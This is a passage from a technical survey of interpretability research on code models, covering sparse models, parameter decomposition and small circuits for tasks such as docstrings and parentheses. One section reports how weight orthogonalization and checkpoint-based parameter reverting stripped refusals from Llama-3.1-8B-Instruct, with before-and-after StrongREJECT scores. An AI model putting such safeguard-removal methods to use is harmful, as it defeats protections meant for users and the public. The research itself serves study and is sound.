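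$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the connection adds to each logit, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. Adding 2 to one token's logit gives 0.5 if the token's probability is one half, but only 0.000002 if it is one in a million. The connection does so little harm through "utions" because other parts of the model make that token very unlikely, which leaves the connection about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN".

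Raw connection sizes can be misleading. One feature responds to newlines in repeated declarations, such as lists of class members in Java. Attention to earlier code drives this feature, although its largest positive connections come from token positions. Attention adds position inputs that almost exactly cancel the input from those connections. Strong negative connections from other whitespace tokens stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

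Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Yet about half of the connections in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, more than the original number of parameters.

Both measures are averages over the training data, so a connection that the model uses only for rare comments about removed functions could have very low effectiveness and still determine the answer in the pandas example. An experimenter would have to measure its effect on that prompt before dismissing it as interference.

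### Models trained with most parameters at zero

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using Python code that GPT-4 models had generated, much of it deliberately simple. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually increased the proportion of zeros, usually over the first half of training, until only about one parameter in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models.

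They then tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node here is much smaller than an attention head. It is one MLP neuron, one channel inside a head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They switched a node off by mean-ablating it at every position, and trained the switches to minimise a combination of task loss and the number of nodes left on. A hard switch has zero gradient almost everywhere, so they used the gradient of a smooth function instead. The standard target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token.

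The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. It works as follows:

1. The opening token is `("` or `('`. An early MLP layer has one neuron that is positive for both, which detects a quote, and another that is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, which identifies its type.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key. Its query at the last position is a positive constant, so it always attends to the opening quote.
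3. The same head uses the type as its value and writes it at the last position, which raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

The connection from the type neuron to the head's value is a fixed parameter, but its score changes between the two prompts because its input changes sign. It promotes the double quote in one prompt and the single quote in the other. The attention weight on the opening quote does not need to change, so comparing attention weights would miss this circuit's response to the type of quote.

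A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head writes `]]` if the average is high enough. As an invented example, suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes it with `]]`, while a flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1 and gets `]`.

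Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a comment containing unmatched open brackets would make the model close a flat list with `]]`, and it did. They also predicted that a very long nested list would lower the average and make the model write `]`. This happened too, both in their model and in dense models of similar ability (ordinary models, with few or no parameters at zero). Adding ten bracket-free tokens to the invented nested list would likewise halve its average to 0.1, so even an unrelated comment can affect a circuit like this.

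The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, to decide between `.add` and `+=`. One head copies the name `current` to the token where the code creates the value, either `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type. The researchers are less certain about this circuit than about the one for strings.

This task also shows why they preferred mean ablation to patching between paired prompts. In one variant, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, though the name varies across pairs, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

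On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on general code. Switching off a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match leading models.

A possible way around the compute requirement is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. When researchers changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote after a double one. A similar test, with a signal for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results from a four-layer model.

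Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which sparse training produced small, interpretable circuits that could be unfaithful to the model's actual computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test than mean ablation. The stricter test gives each unimportant node values from other inputs instead of its average.

### Describing single parameters

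If the surviving parameters in a sparse model are meaningful, we should be able to describe when each one matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated these descriptions for MLP parameters. They set one parameter to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those contexts. For instance, a function might return true when the current token is a number from 200 to 202.

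To test a function $f$, they removed the parameter everywhere except where $f$ was true. The recovery score is

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0}$$

where the three losses are those of the model with the parameter active only where $f$ is true ($\text{CE}_f$), active everywhere ($\text{CE}_0$) and removed everywhere ($\text{CE}_\varnothing$). A good description has a recovery near 1, and its opposite, "everywhere except where $f$ is true", has a recovery near 0. The researchers required at least 0.75 for the first and at most 0.25 for the second, and rejected functions that were true at more than half of all positions. The shares of nonzero parameters that passed were:

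| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliable over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture, and the sparse one has about six times as many reliably describable parameters. The study had no dense Python model, so some of the Python model's higher figure may come from code being more regular than prose. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the parameters with a large effect could be reliably described. The descriptions cover only when a parameter matters, not what it does in those cases, and most parameters could not be reliably described even in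 this limited sense.

### Splitting parameters into parts

In a dense model, a single parameter usually has no clear role, and an attention head may have several. Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting the model's parameters into parts that add up to the original, with as few parts as possible used on any input.

The first version of this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), scored the parts with gradients, ran the model with only the top few, and trained these to reproduce the full model's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe three problems with APD: each part was as large as the whole model, the experimenter had to choose the number of active parts in advance, and gradient scores are often poor estimates of a part's real effect.

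Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) avoids all three problems. It splits each matrix into subcomponents that read along one direction and write along one direction:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

The form is the same as in the singular value decomposition, but training sets the directions according to how the model uses them, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. For each input, small trained networks predict an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so a subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.

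Training minimises four losses. The first penalises differences between the original matrices and the sums of their subcomponents. The second penalises changes in the model's output under the random masks, and the third does the same with masks in one layer at a time. The fourth penalises high importances, since otherwise the method could assign high importance to every subcomponent. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in several toy models, including some that APD could not decompose in practice.

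*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extended the approach to a small language model with a method called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Its main addition is a loss that uses the most damaging masks found by a search, rather than only random ones. If two subcomponents add +2 and −2 to a logit, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing just one changes it. VPD requires the output to be preserved under every combination of removals among the unimportant subcomponents, so it has to count both as important. Another new loss penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, to discourage the method from combining unrelated mechanisms. VPD keeps the random masks and the penalty on importance, and also penalises the size of the part of the original matrices that the subcomponents leave out.

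The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and its training text was the Pile, a large general collection. VPD found about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which 205 were in use at an average position. The loss of the original model was 2.71, and the decomposed versions compare with it as follows:

| Subcomponents included | Loss | Share of original training compute that gives the same loss |
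|---|---|---|
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents that VPD marks as important predict text only as well as the original model did about an eighth of the way through its training, so they miss much of what the model learned after that. The decomposition also broke down under a longer search for damaging masks, with the KL divergence from the original model rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such masks would not be desirable, but they acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust at 160 steps.

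VPD avoids one weakness of transcoders, which tend to split a feature into narrower ones as more features become available. VPD used between about 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents across an eightfold range in the number available. It also reproduced the model's output with fewer active parts than transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective.

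The attention results matter most for methods that score heads. In the layer examined most closely, every query and key subcomponent spanned more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing others had little effect. If a code model spreads its response to a comment over several heads in the same way, ranking the heads would split the effect of one mechanism across several modest scores.

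An experimenter could apply a decomposition to the pandas example by comparing each subcomponent's importance when the prompt contains the relevant comment with its importance when the prompt contains the control. The directions $u_c$ and $v_c$ would be the same for both prompts, so any difference in importance would reflect a difference in how the model uses the subcomponent. Because the importance is predicted by a network, the experimenter should confirm it by removing the subcomponent and measuring the logit difference.

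### Removing a direction

Researchers can also edit parameters to test whether a particular direction in the residual stream matters. If $W$ is a matrix that writes to the stream and $r$ is a vector of length 1, weight orthogonalization replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W - r(r^\top W)$$

For any input $x$, the new output is $Wx - r(r^\top Wx)$, which has no component along $r$. Suppose $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the original output is (2, 1). The component along $r$ is 2, so the edit subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to $r$. Removing the direction from the whole model requires the same edit to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the token vectors.

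The removed part, $r(r^\top W)$, has the same form as a subcomponent in SPD, but here the experimenter chooses the direction it writes, $r$, and $W$ then determines the direction it reads, $r^\top W$.

For the pandas comment, $r$ could be the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with relevant comments and control prompts. If the edited model no longer switched from `df` to `pd`, something along $r$ would be necessary for the comment to work. But the edit applies to every prompt and position, so it could also remove unrelated information that shares the direction. A fair test would include random directions and ordinary code without the comment. The edit also doesn't locate the parameters that produce the effect, because it changes every matrix that writes along $r$, including ones that contribute nothing to the answer.

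The edit is best known for stopping chat models from refusing harmful requests, though researchers have also applied it to directions linked to correct code. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Matryoshka Attribution*, where it changed 27.6% of the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's score on StrongREJECT, where higher scores mean more help with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 68.6, while its accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K hardly changed.

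### Comparing two checkpoints

Arora and colleagues' own method looks for a much smaller set of parameters. It first learned to rank components by their activations. Each component's output is a mixture of its normal value and its value on a second prompt, and training adjusts the ranking scores so that the answer is preserved when the top $k$ components keep their normal values. The number $k$ is random at each step, so a single ranking has to work for circuits of every size. Each circuit contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is called Matryoshka attribution, after the Russian nesting dolls.

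That comparison doesn't work for parameters, which have no second value on another prompt. The parameter version therefore compares two checkpoints, meaning two saved versions of the same model:

$$\theta^* = \theta_1 + \alpha \odot (\theta_2 - \theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are sets of parameters, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The mask $\alpha$ determines how far each parameter moves from its first value to its second. For the test on refusals, $\theta_1$ was the chat model and $\theta_2$ was the base model it was trained from. The researchers scored whole matrix rows, and used reinforcement learning with an automated judge of the answers to find the rows responsible for refusals.

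Restoring 1% of the 8B model's parameters to their base values raised its StrongREJECT score from 2.6 to 84.0. GSM8K accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.5%, and the score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7% to 71.7%. Restoring the same number of parameters chosen by a gradient-based ranking did worse, with 59.5 on StrongREJECT and 47.5% on instruction following. Reverting a small part of the change from base to chat model was therefore enough to undo refusals without much other damage.

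This method shows where training changed a behaviour, not where the model responds to a comment. If a head that responds to comments kept its Llama 2 parameters in CodeLlama, $\theta_2 - \theta_1$ would be zero for those parameters, and the method could not attribute any of the behaviour to that head, even if the answer depended on it. Conversely, a parameter that changed during training could raise the score of `pd` whether or not the prompt contains the comment.

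An experimenter could connect the two questions by running both checkpoints on both prompts. Suppose the relevant comment, compared with its control, raises the logit difference by 0.5 in the older checkpoint and by 2.7 in the newer one. The further training then accounts for 2.2 of the comment's effect, and a search for the responsible parameters could target that number instead of the refusal score.

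## Circuits found in small programming tasks

Tracing a comment's effect through a whole code model is difficult, so researchers have started with tasks that have single-token answers and templated prompts. The tasks below are naming the next argument in a docstring, looking up a variable's value, closing parentheses, and linking a variable to its declared type.

For all of them, one can ask whether the circuit carries the content of the context or the position where the answer can be found. In the pandas example, a head that turned the comment into a preference for `pd` would carry content, while one that pointed a later head to the import line would carry a position.

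### The next argument in a docstring

A docstring is the description below the first line of a Python function. One common style lists the arguments in order, each after `:param`:

```python
def send(self, cloud, load, size, files, plate, last):
    """river table

    :param load: green stone
    :param size: early window
    :param
```

In 2023, researchers traced how a small model predicts that the next word should be `files`. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, and was trained on English text and Python code. The names in the prompts were random words, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

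On simpler prompts, where the docstring started with the first argument, the model chose the right name about 75% of the time. It seemed to use at least two methods there, counting the lines and finding the name that follows `size` in the definition. The extra arguments in the prompt above make counting give the wrong answer, which isolates the second method. Accuracy on prompts with these extra arguments was 56%, compared with 17% for guessing among the names. On average, the right name's logit was only 0.5 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong name.

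The circuit works in three steps (heads are labelled by layer and number, both starting at zero):

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 passes it on to `files`. The position of `files` now holds a record of the name before it.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 works as an induction head. At the last `param`, it attends to the word that followed the previous `param`, which is `size`, and copies it to the last position.
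3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this copy of `size` to find the position with the matching record, and copy `files` from there into the answer.

The evidence comes from noising with three kinds of altered prompt, using 50 prompts each. Replacing `files` in the definition with another word showed that heads 3.0 and 3.6 move the name to the end. Replacing `load` and `size` in the definition revealed the route through the comma. Replacing the same two names in the docstring revealed head 1.4's role at the last `param`. In both places, `size` mattered far more than `load`.

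This circuit carries both position and content, mostly in different heads. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 move the name `size`, which the circuit uses only to find `files`. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 carry the answer. They stood out whichever names the researchers replaced, because their output depends on both where they read and what they find there. Patching their whole output in a single experiment could not have separated these two effects.

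Head 1.4 also has to attend more to the latest docstring line than to the one before it. The position information it needs comes, unexpectedly, from head 0.4, which gives all tokens roughly the same attention score. Head 0.4's attention to the first token therefore falls as the text gets longer, which indicates how far along a position is. When the researchers swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at `load` and `size`, head 1.4 switched which line it attended to more, while swapping the model's ordinary position signals had little effect. The model therefore uses the dilution of attention by added text, although this dilution makes prompts harder to compare.

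To test the whole circuit, the researchers kept eight heads intact and replaced the values of all the others with values from altered prompts. Accuracy was 42%, compared with 56% for the full model. Keeping three more heads intact raised it to 58%. Removing two other heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%. The researchers did not explain why one of those two, head 2.2, pushes the model away from the correct answer.

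They also ran into a problem with controls that is specific to code. They replaced `param` with `arg`, assuming the two were equivalent, but found that head 0.2 treats `param` differently. It also treats `self` differently from ordinary argument names. A control comment that swaps one programming keyword for another could have the same problem.

### A chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a model from scratch on a single task. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. These are the lines that matter in one of their examples:

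```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, and finding it takes three steps, or hops. Other lines contain unrelated chains or branches of the same chain. The model has 12 layers with eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters. It answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

The researchers changed the 8 to another digit and copied activations from the changed program into the original run. If the model then gave the new digit, the copied activation carried the value. In the example, the value appeared at the `8`, at `b` in `q = b`, at `q` in `z = q`, and finally at `z` and the colon in the last line. Patching single heads gave the following division of labour:

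| Stage | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Moving the value to the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model stores the value in a similar form at each position.

A head can read only earlier tokens, so the copying at `b` and `q` takes place before the model has read which variable the last line queries. The model must therefore work out values for variables that the program never queries. It doesn't seem to collect these values in one place, since linear classifiers predicted them from the end of each line with at most 31% accuracy.

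Changing only the digit reveals heads that carry content, because both programs have the same variable names and so the same places to look. To study the names as well, the researchers looked for separate number and name directions in the residual stream entering layer 6. They found 10 directions that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable to the left of the equals sign. Swapping only the number directions between programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87%. One position can therefore hold both a value and the name used to find it. The study did not trace how the heads match one name with another.

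The mechanism developed in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the model learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, where long chains often start. Between about 34,000 and 105,400 steps, the model learned to follow chains, and accuracy rose above 99%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

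The first-line shortcut remained in the finished model. When a chain of two or more hops starts on the first line, the number goes straight to the colon in an early layer instead of passing along the chain. The shortcut depends on the length of the program. With the answer on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. With the answer further down, the model handled programs of up to 25 lines and chains of up to 13 hops, although it had seen at most four hops in training. Adding a few irrelevant assignments could therefore make this model miss a value it would otherwise find, because of the shortcut rather than the circuit for following chains.

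The trace is also incomplete for four-hop programs, where the signal disappeared after the second position in the chain even though the model still gave the right answer.

### Closing parentheses in CodeLlama-7B

Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama-7B finishes lines such as this:

```python
#print a string 12
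print(str(str(12
```

The right continuation is `)))`, which is one token in CodeLlama's vocabulary. The 168 prompts called for a token of two, three or four closing parentheses. The model was always right when the answer was two or four parentheses, but only 76.2% of the time when it was three. All the failures were on prompts with nine to eleven open parentheses, so deep nesting is a likely cause.

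The researchers measured direct contributions to the logit difference between the right token and one with one parenthesis fewer. When the answer was `))`, the right token typically became the model's top choice at layer 25 of 32. For three or four parentheses, this happened only in the last layers. Attention layers contributed as much as MLP layers or more, mainly in layers 27, 30 and 31. With `str` calls and an answer of `))`, the MLPs in layers 22 and 27 helped the most, while those in layers 28 and 30 pushed towards the wrong token.

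Two heads stood out, L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) and L27H24. Both attend mainly to the name of a function call that is still open. L30H0 then promotes the right number of closing parentheses, while L27H24 always promotes two, which helps when the answer is `))` and hurts otherwise. Scoring the heads by attention alone would have missed this difference.

The study did not alter any activations or claim a full circuit, and it compared two tokens on the same prompt rather than two prompts. A follow-up, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), filled some of these gaps. It tested seven models on similar prompts and added a version with a single closing parenthesis. It counted a head as correct if the head's own output ranked the right token above the three other options. In CodeLlama-7B, head L30H0 was right almost 100% of the time on all four versions of the task, while the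 whole model averaged 96%. None of the model's other 1,023 heads reached 70% accuracy on more than two versions.

The follow-up also suggests why some MLP contributions hurt. A single MLP neuron can only add or subtract a fixed vector. One neuron in layer 19 subtracts its vector when the answer is `)`, which promotes `)`. It adds the vector when the answer is `))))`, which promotes `))))` but also the incorrect `)))`.

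Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads raised CodeLlama-7B's accuracy from 87% to about 100% on the version with four parentheses. With 20 heads strengthened, its score on HumanEval fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, a difference of one problem. This shows that the selected heads can produce the right answer when strengthened, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on them.

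They also ranked heads by activation patching, using prompts in which one open parenthesis became two. In CodeLlama-7B, three of the top five heads were the same under both rankings, and strengthening only those three raised accuracy to about 100%. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads did the same, so the model has more than one way to get the answer. Gradient estimates, which take less compute, did not produce reasonably faithful circuits in their preliminary tests.

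Strengthening heads that matter for a task can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy was about 100% when Rai and colleagues strengthened ten heads that promote the answer directly, but fell to 4% when they also strengthened five heads that work at earlier positions. Head D in the pandas example would be like those five, since it affects the answer only through A and E.

Head L30H0 passed the 70% mark on all four versions of the task in CodeLlama, but on only two in Llama 2, CodeLlama's base model. Further training on code seems to have improved a head that could already partly perform the task, although nobody has traced that change in the head's parameters.

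### Types in Python, Java and Go

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo) examines whether a model uses the same heads to link a variable to its type in different programming languages. Java puts the type before the name, as in `int x`, while Go puts it after, as in `var x int`. A head that only reads the previous token would find the type in Java but not in Go.

The study covered three general language models, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. The researchers looked for heads that gave their largest attention weight to the correct type whenever the model processed a variable's name. Each model had heads that did this in every generated example in Python, Java and Go. The researchers called them type-mover heads.

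They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. A probe trained on one language also worked on the others, with accuracies between 0.72 and 1.00 across the three models. Finally, they zero-ablated the type-mover heads and applied the same probes again. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Probe trained on | Python: normal, ablated | Java: normal, ablated | Go: normal, ablated |
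|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1.00, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.65 | 1.00, 0.35 |
| Java | 1.00, 0.45 | 1.00, 0.85 | 1.00, 0.75 |
| Go | 0.95, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.50 | 1.00, 0.40 |

Probes trained on the outputs of the type-mover heads were perfectly accurate and also worked on other languages. So these heads carry the type itself, in a form similar enough across all three languages for one probe to decode it.

The evidence that the models use this content is weaker. A probe can find information that later layers do not use, and the study did not measure how the ablation affects the code the models write. It also did not ablate random heads for comparison. Zero ablation can produce activations unlike those the probe was trained on, which could lower the probe's accuracy even if other heads also supply the type.

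North and colleagues suggest that models may translate other languages into a Python-like form, because after the ablation, Java and Go probes still worked on their own language while Python probes did not. The Go probe for Llama 2 is an exception, at 0.40, and the researchers present the idea as something to investigate.

A larger study of code models gives further reason for caution about circuits shared between languages. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make ten code models choose Python over Rust, C# or PHP in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*. Each prompt contained a short function followed by a comment such as `# language: python`, and the model had to start the next function. The comparison prompt had the same function and comment for another language.

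When the search could keep up to 12 components, the circuit it found beat random sets of the same size in one of 15 combinations of base model and language. With a limit of 40, this rose to six. Most of the components were MLPs, and their layers followed no common pattern across models. In CodeLlama-7B, the larger search returned the same single MLP for Rust and PHP, but that MLP beat the random sets only for Rust. Copying a circuit's activations into the Python prompt reversed the preference in only two of 45 tests, which included instruction-tuned models.

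This doesn't contradict the results on types, because choosing a language and tracking a type are different tasks, and a model could share components for one but not the other. So a finding about types is weak evidence about how a model handles programming languages in general.

### Which comparisons change the context

The comparisons in these studies are more relevant to the pandas comment when they change the information in the context but keep the line to complete the same.

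| Task | What the experimenters changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | `files` in the definition | Real context change: the right answer changes with it |
| Docstring | `load` and `size` in the definition | Context change that removes the link to the answer |
| Assignments | The digit at the start of the chain | Real context change: one fact swapped |
| Parentheses, first study | Nothing in the prompt, only the token compared | No context change |
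| Parentheses, patching in the follow-up | One open parenthesis became two | Syntax of the unfinished line |
| Variable types | Python, Java or Go | Syntax, with the same kind of fact to find |
| Choice of language | The example function and the language comments | Context and syntax together |

The docstring and assignment studies are the best templates for an experiment on comments. The string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues belongs with the work on parentheses, because its contrasting prompts differ in the opening quote of the string the model has to close. The choice-of-language prompts are superficially the most similar to the pandas comment, since a comment affects the next token. But the example function changes along with the comment, so the effect of the comment alone is unknown.

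The pandas comment needs two separate contrasts. Swapping `removed` for `retained` tests for heads that carry the comment's description of the function. Changing the import line to `import pandas as pan` would change the correct first token from `pd` to `pan` while leaving the comment the same. This second change would affect the head that copies the name, but not a head that carries only the position of the import line.

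### From small models to deployed ones

Studying a small model can show that a mechanism is possible and give researchers something specific to look for in a larger one. From the docstring circuit, for example, they can predict that heads which copy a name will depend on earlier heads that mark where it is. They cannot predict which heads do this in a deployed code model, or whether MLPs contribute, since the docstring model has none. The assignment model learned only one task, and its first-line shortcut reflects how the researchers generated the programs.

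The assignment model works out values as it reads each line, but the evidence suggests that the pretrained text models Oh and Demberg studied apply a swap only when the question arrives. Real code models could do either, and an experiment that patches only the last position would miss much of the line-by-line computation.

Even pretrained models of similar size may use different heads for the same task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models with about a billion parameters on finding the city that goes with a name. In OLMo 1B, ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 32.0 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for random heads. In Pythia, ablating the corresponding group lowered it by 5.8 points, less than the 7.6 for random heads. Many of the Pythia heads that seemed to attend to the right city were mainly attention sinks.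 Excluding sinks revealed a group that did affect accuracy, but the same filter would have removed the real circuit from OLMo.

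## Larger code models given comments, tests, examples or documentation

Studies of models with 1 to 15 billion parameters use material such as comments, unit tests, worked examples and calls to outdated library functions, which is more realistic than templated lines. Most of them don't vary the context and instead compare something else, such as right and wrong answers. The main exception is a study of comments that contradict the code, which changes a word or two at a time and also intervenes inside the model.

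### Comments that contradict the code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python programs in three versions each. This snippet follows the pattern of their example:

```python
# Check whether n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

print(compute(4))
```

In the first version, the comment and the code agree, and the program prints `True`. In the second, `odd` replaces `even` in the comment, but the program still prints `True`. In the third, `1` replaces `0` in the code, so the program prints `False` although the comment suggests `True`. In some programs, the misleading cue was a name instead of a comment. Every change kept the number of tokens the same for all four models, so the rest of the program stayed in the same positions.

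The models were CodeLlama-7B-Python and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all now old. Each model first predicted the program's output. In a second task, it wrote a unit test with three assertions, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched what the code actually does:

| Model | Output, cue and code agree | Output, cue changed | Output, code changed | Assertions, cue and code agree | Assertions, cue changed | Assertions, code changed |
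|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% | 81.1–81.5% | 49.6% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% | 89.6% | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 77.8% | 50.7% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% | 83.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% |

The first two columns give the clearest comparison because the code is identical and only the cue differs. Changing the cue lowered accuracy by 20 to 44 points. Part of the drop in the third column may have a different cause, since changing the code can also make a program more unusual and so harder to predict. Up to 49% of the predicted outputs were the wrong answer that the cue suggested, so the models were responding to the cue's meaning.

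These percentages overstate how often a wrong comment would mislead a model in practice, because the researchers kept a pair of programs only if at least one model got the consistent version right and followed the misleading cue in the other version.

Up to 15% of the assertions passed only because their inputs didn't expose the conflict. For example, if a comment describes a check for positive numbers but the code also accepts zero, assertions about 5 and −5 pass under either reading. Only an assertion about 0 would reveal the difference.

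To find where the conflict affects the answer, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream between two versions of a program, one token and one layer at a time, and measured the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_D}{m_S - m_D}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between the two candidate answers, $S$ is the run that supplies the vector and $D$ is the run that receives it. As an invented example, let $m$ be 3 in the first run and −1 in the second. A copied vector that raises the second run's value to 1 has a recovery of 0.5. The researchers repeated this at every layer and every token from the first change onwards, and they patched in both directions. For output prediction, they found the strongest effects in three places:

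| Token patched | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Best recovery (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between with a recovery of at least 0.3 | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows follow almost entirely from how a transformer works. At the input, the two runs differ only at the changed tokens, so copying the vectors at all of those tokens reproduces the other run and gives a recovery of 1. After the last layer, the logits depend only on the vector at the last position, so copying that vector also gives a recovery of 1.

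The middle row is more informative about these models. In one program, the effect of changing `even` to `odd` in the comment was recoverable at the token `0` in the code. At least one attention head in Qwen2.5-7B must therefore have moved information from the comment to the code before the model reached the end of the prompt. Such tokens were rare. There were 2,640 in 720 runs, an average of 3.67 per run, but the median was one, so a small number of runs had many of them.

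The pattern for unit tests was similar. The in-between tokens in the prompt had their strongest effect around layers 8 to 10, while tokens in the already generated part of the assertion had theirs around layers 11 to 13. Both groups had a median recovery of 0.54 and made up about 5% of the positions tested. An experiment that patched only the prompt would therefore miss some of the places where the conflict affects a longer answer.

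These models evidently pass some information along as they process the prompt, like the small model trained on chains of assignments, so experiments on code models should patch positions throughout it.

The study patched the whole residual stream, so it does not identify any heads, but its results narrow the search for them. CodeLlama-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so patching every head at every position of a 40-token prompt takes 40,960 runs. If one in-between token has its strongest effect after layer 10, patching only the heads at that token in layers 0 to 10 takes 352 runs.

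Recovery scores also do not show the size of the effect. Abdelsalam and colleagues included any pair of runs whose logit differences were at least 0.1 apart, so a recovery of 0.5 can mean a shift of 0.05 or of several logits. Matching the tokens controls for length and position, but the study did not test an edit that keeps the meaning the same, such as replacing `Check` with `Test`. The programs were single short functions, and the researchers point out that larger files and repositories often lack pairs with matching tokens, so their method may not transfer directly.

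Swapping `removed` for `retained` in the pandas comment follows the same design, but the pandas comment is true and the model should follow it. Here, the model has to ignore the comment to answer correctly. Strengthening a head that makes the model follow comments would therefore help in the pandas case and hurt in this one.

### Tests and problem descriptions

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, concluded that successful code generation depends on attending to the tests the solution has to pass rather than the description of the task. They studied Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on MBPP, a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and the line `# Solution:`.

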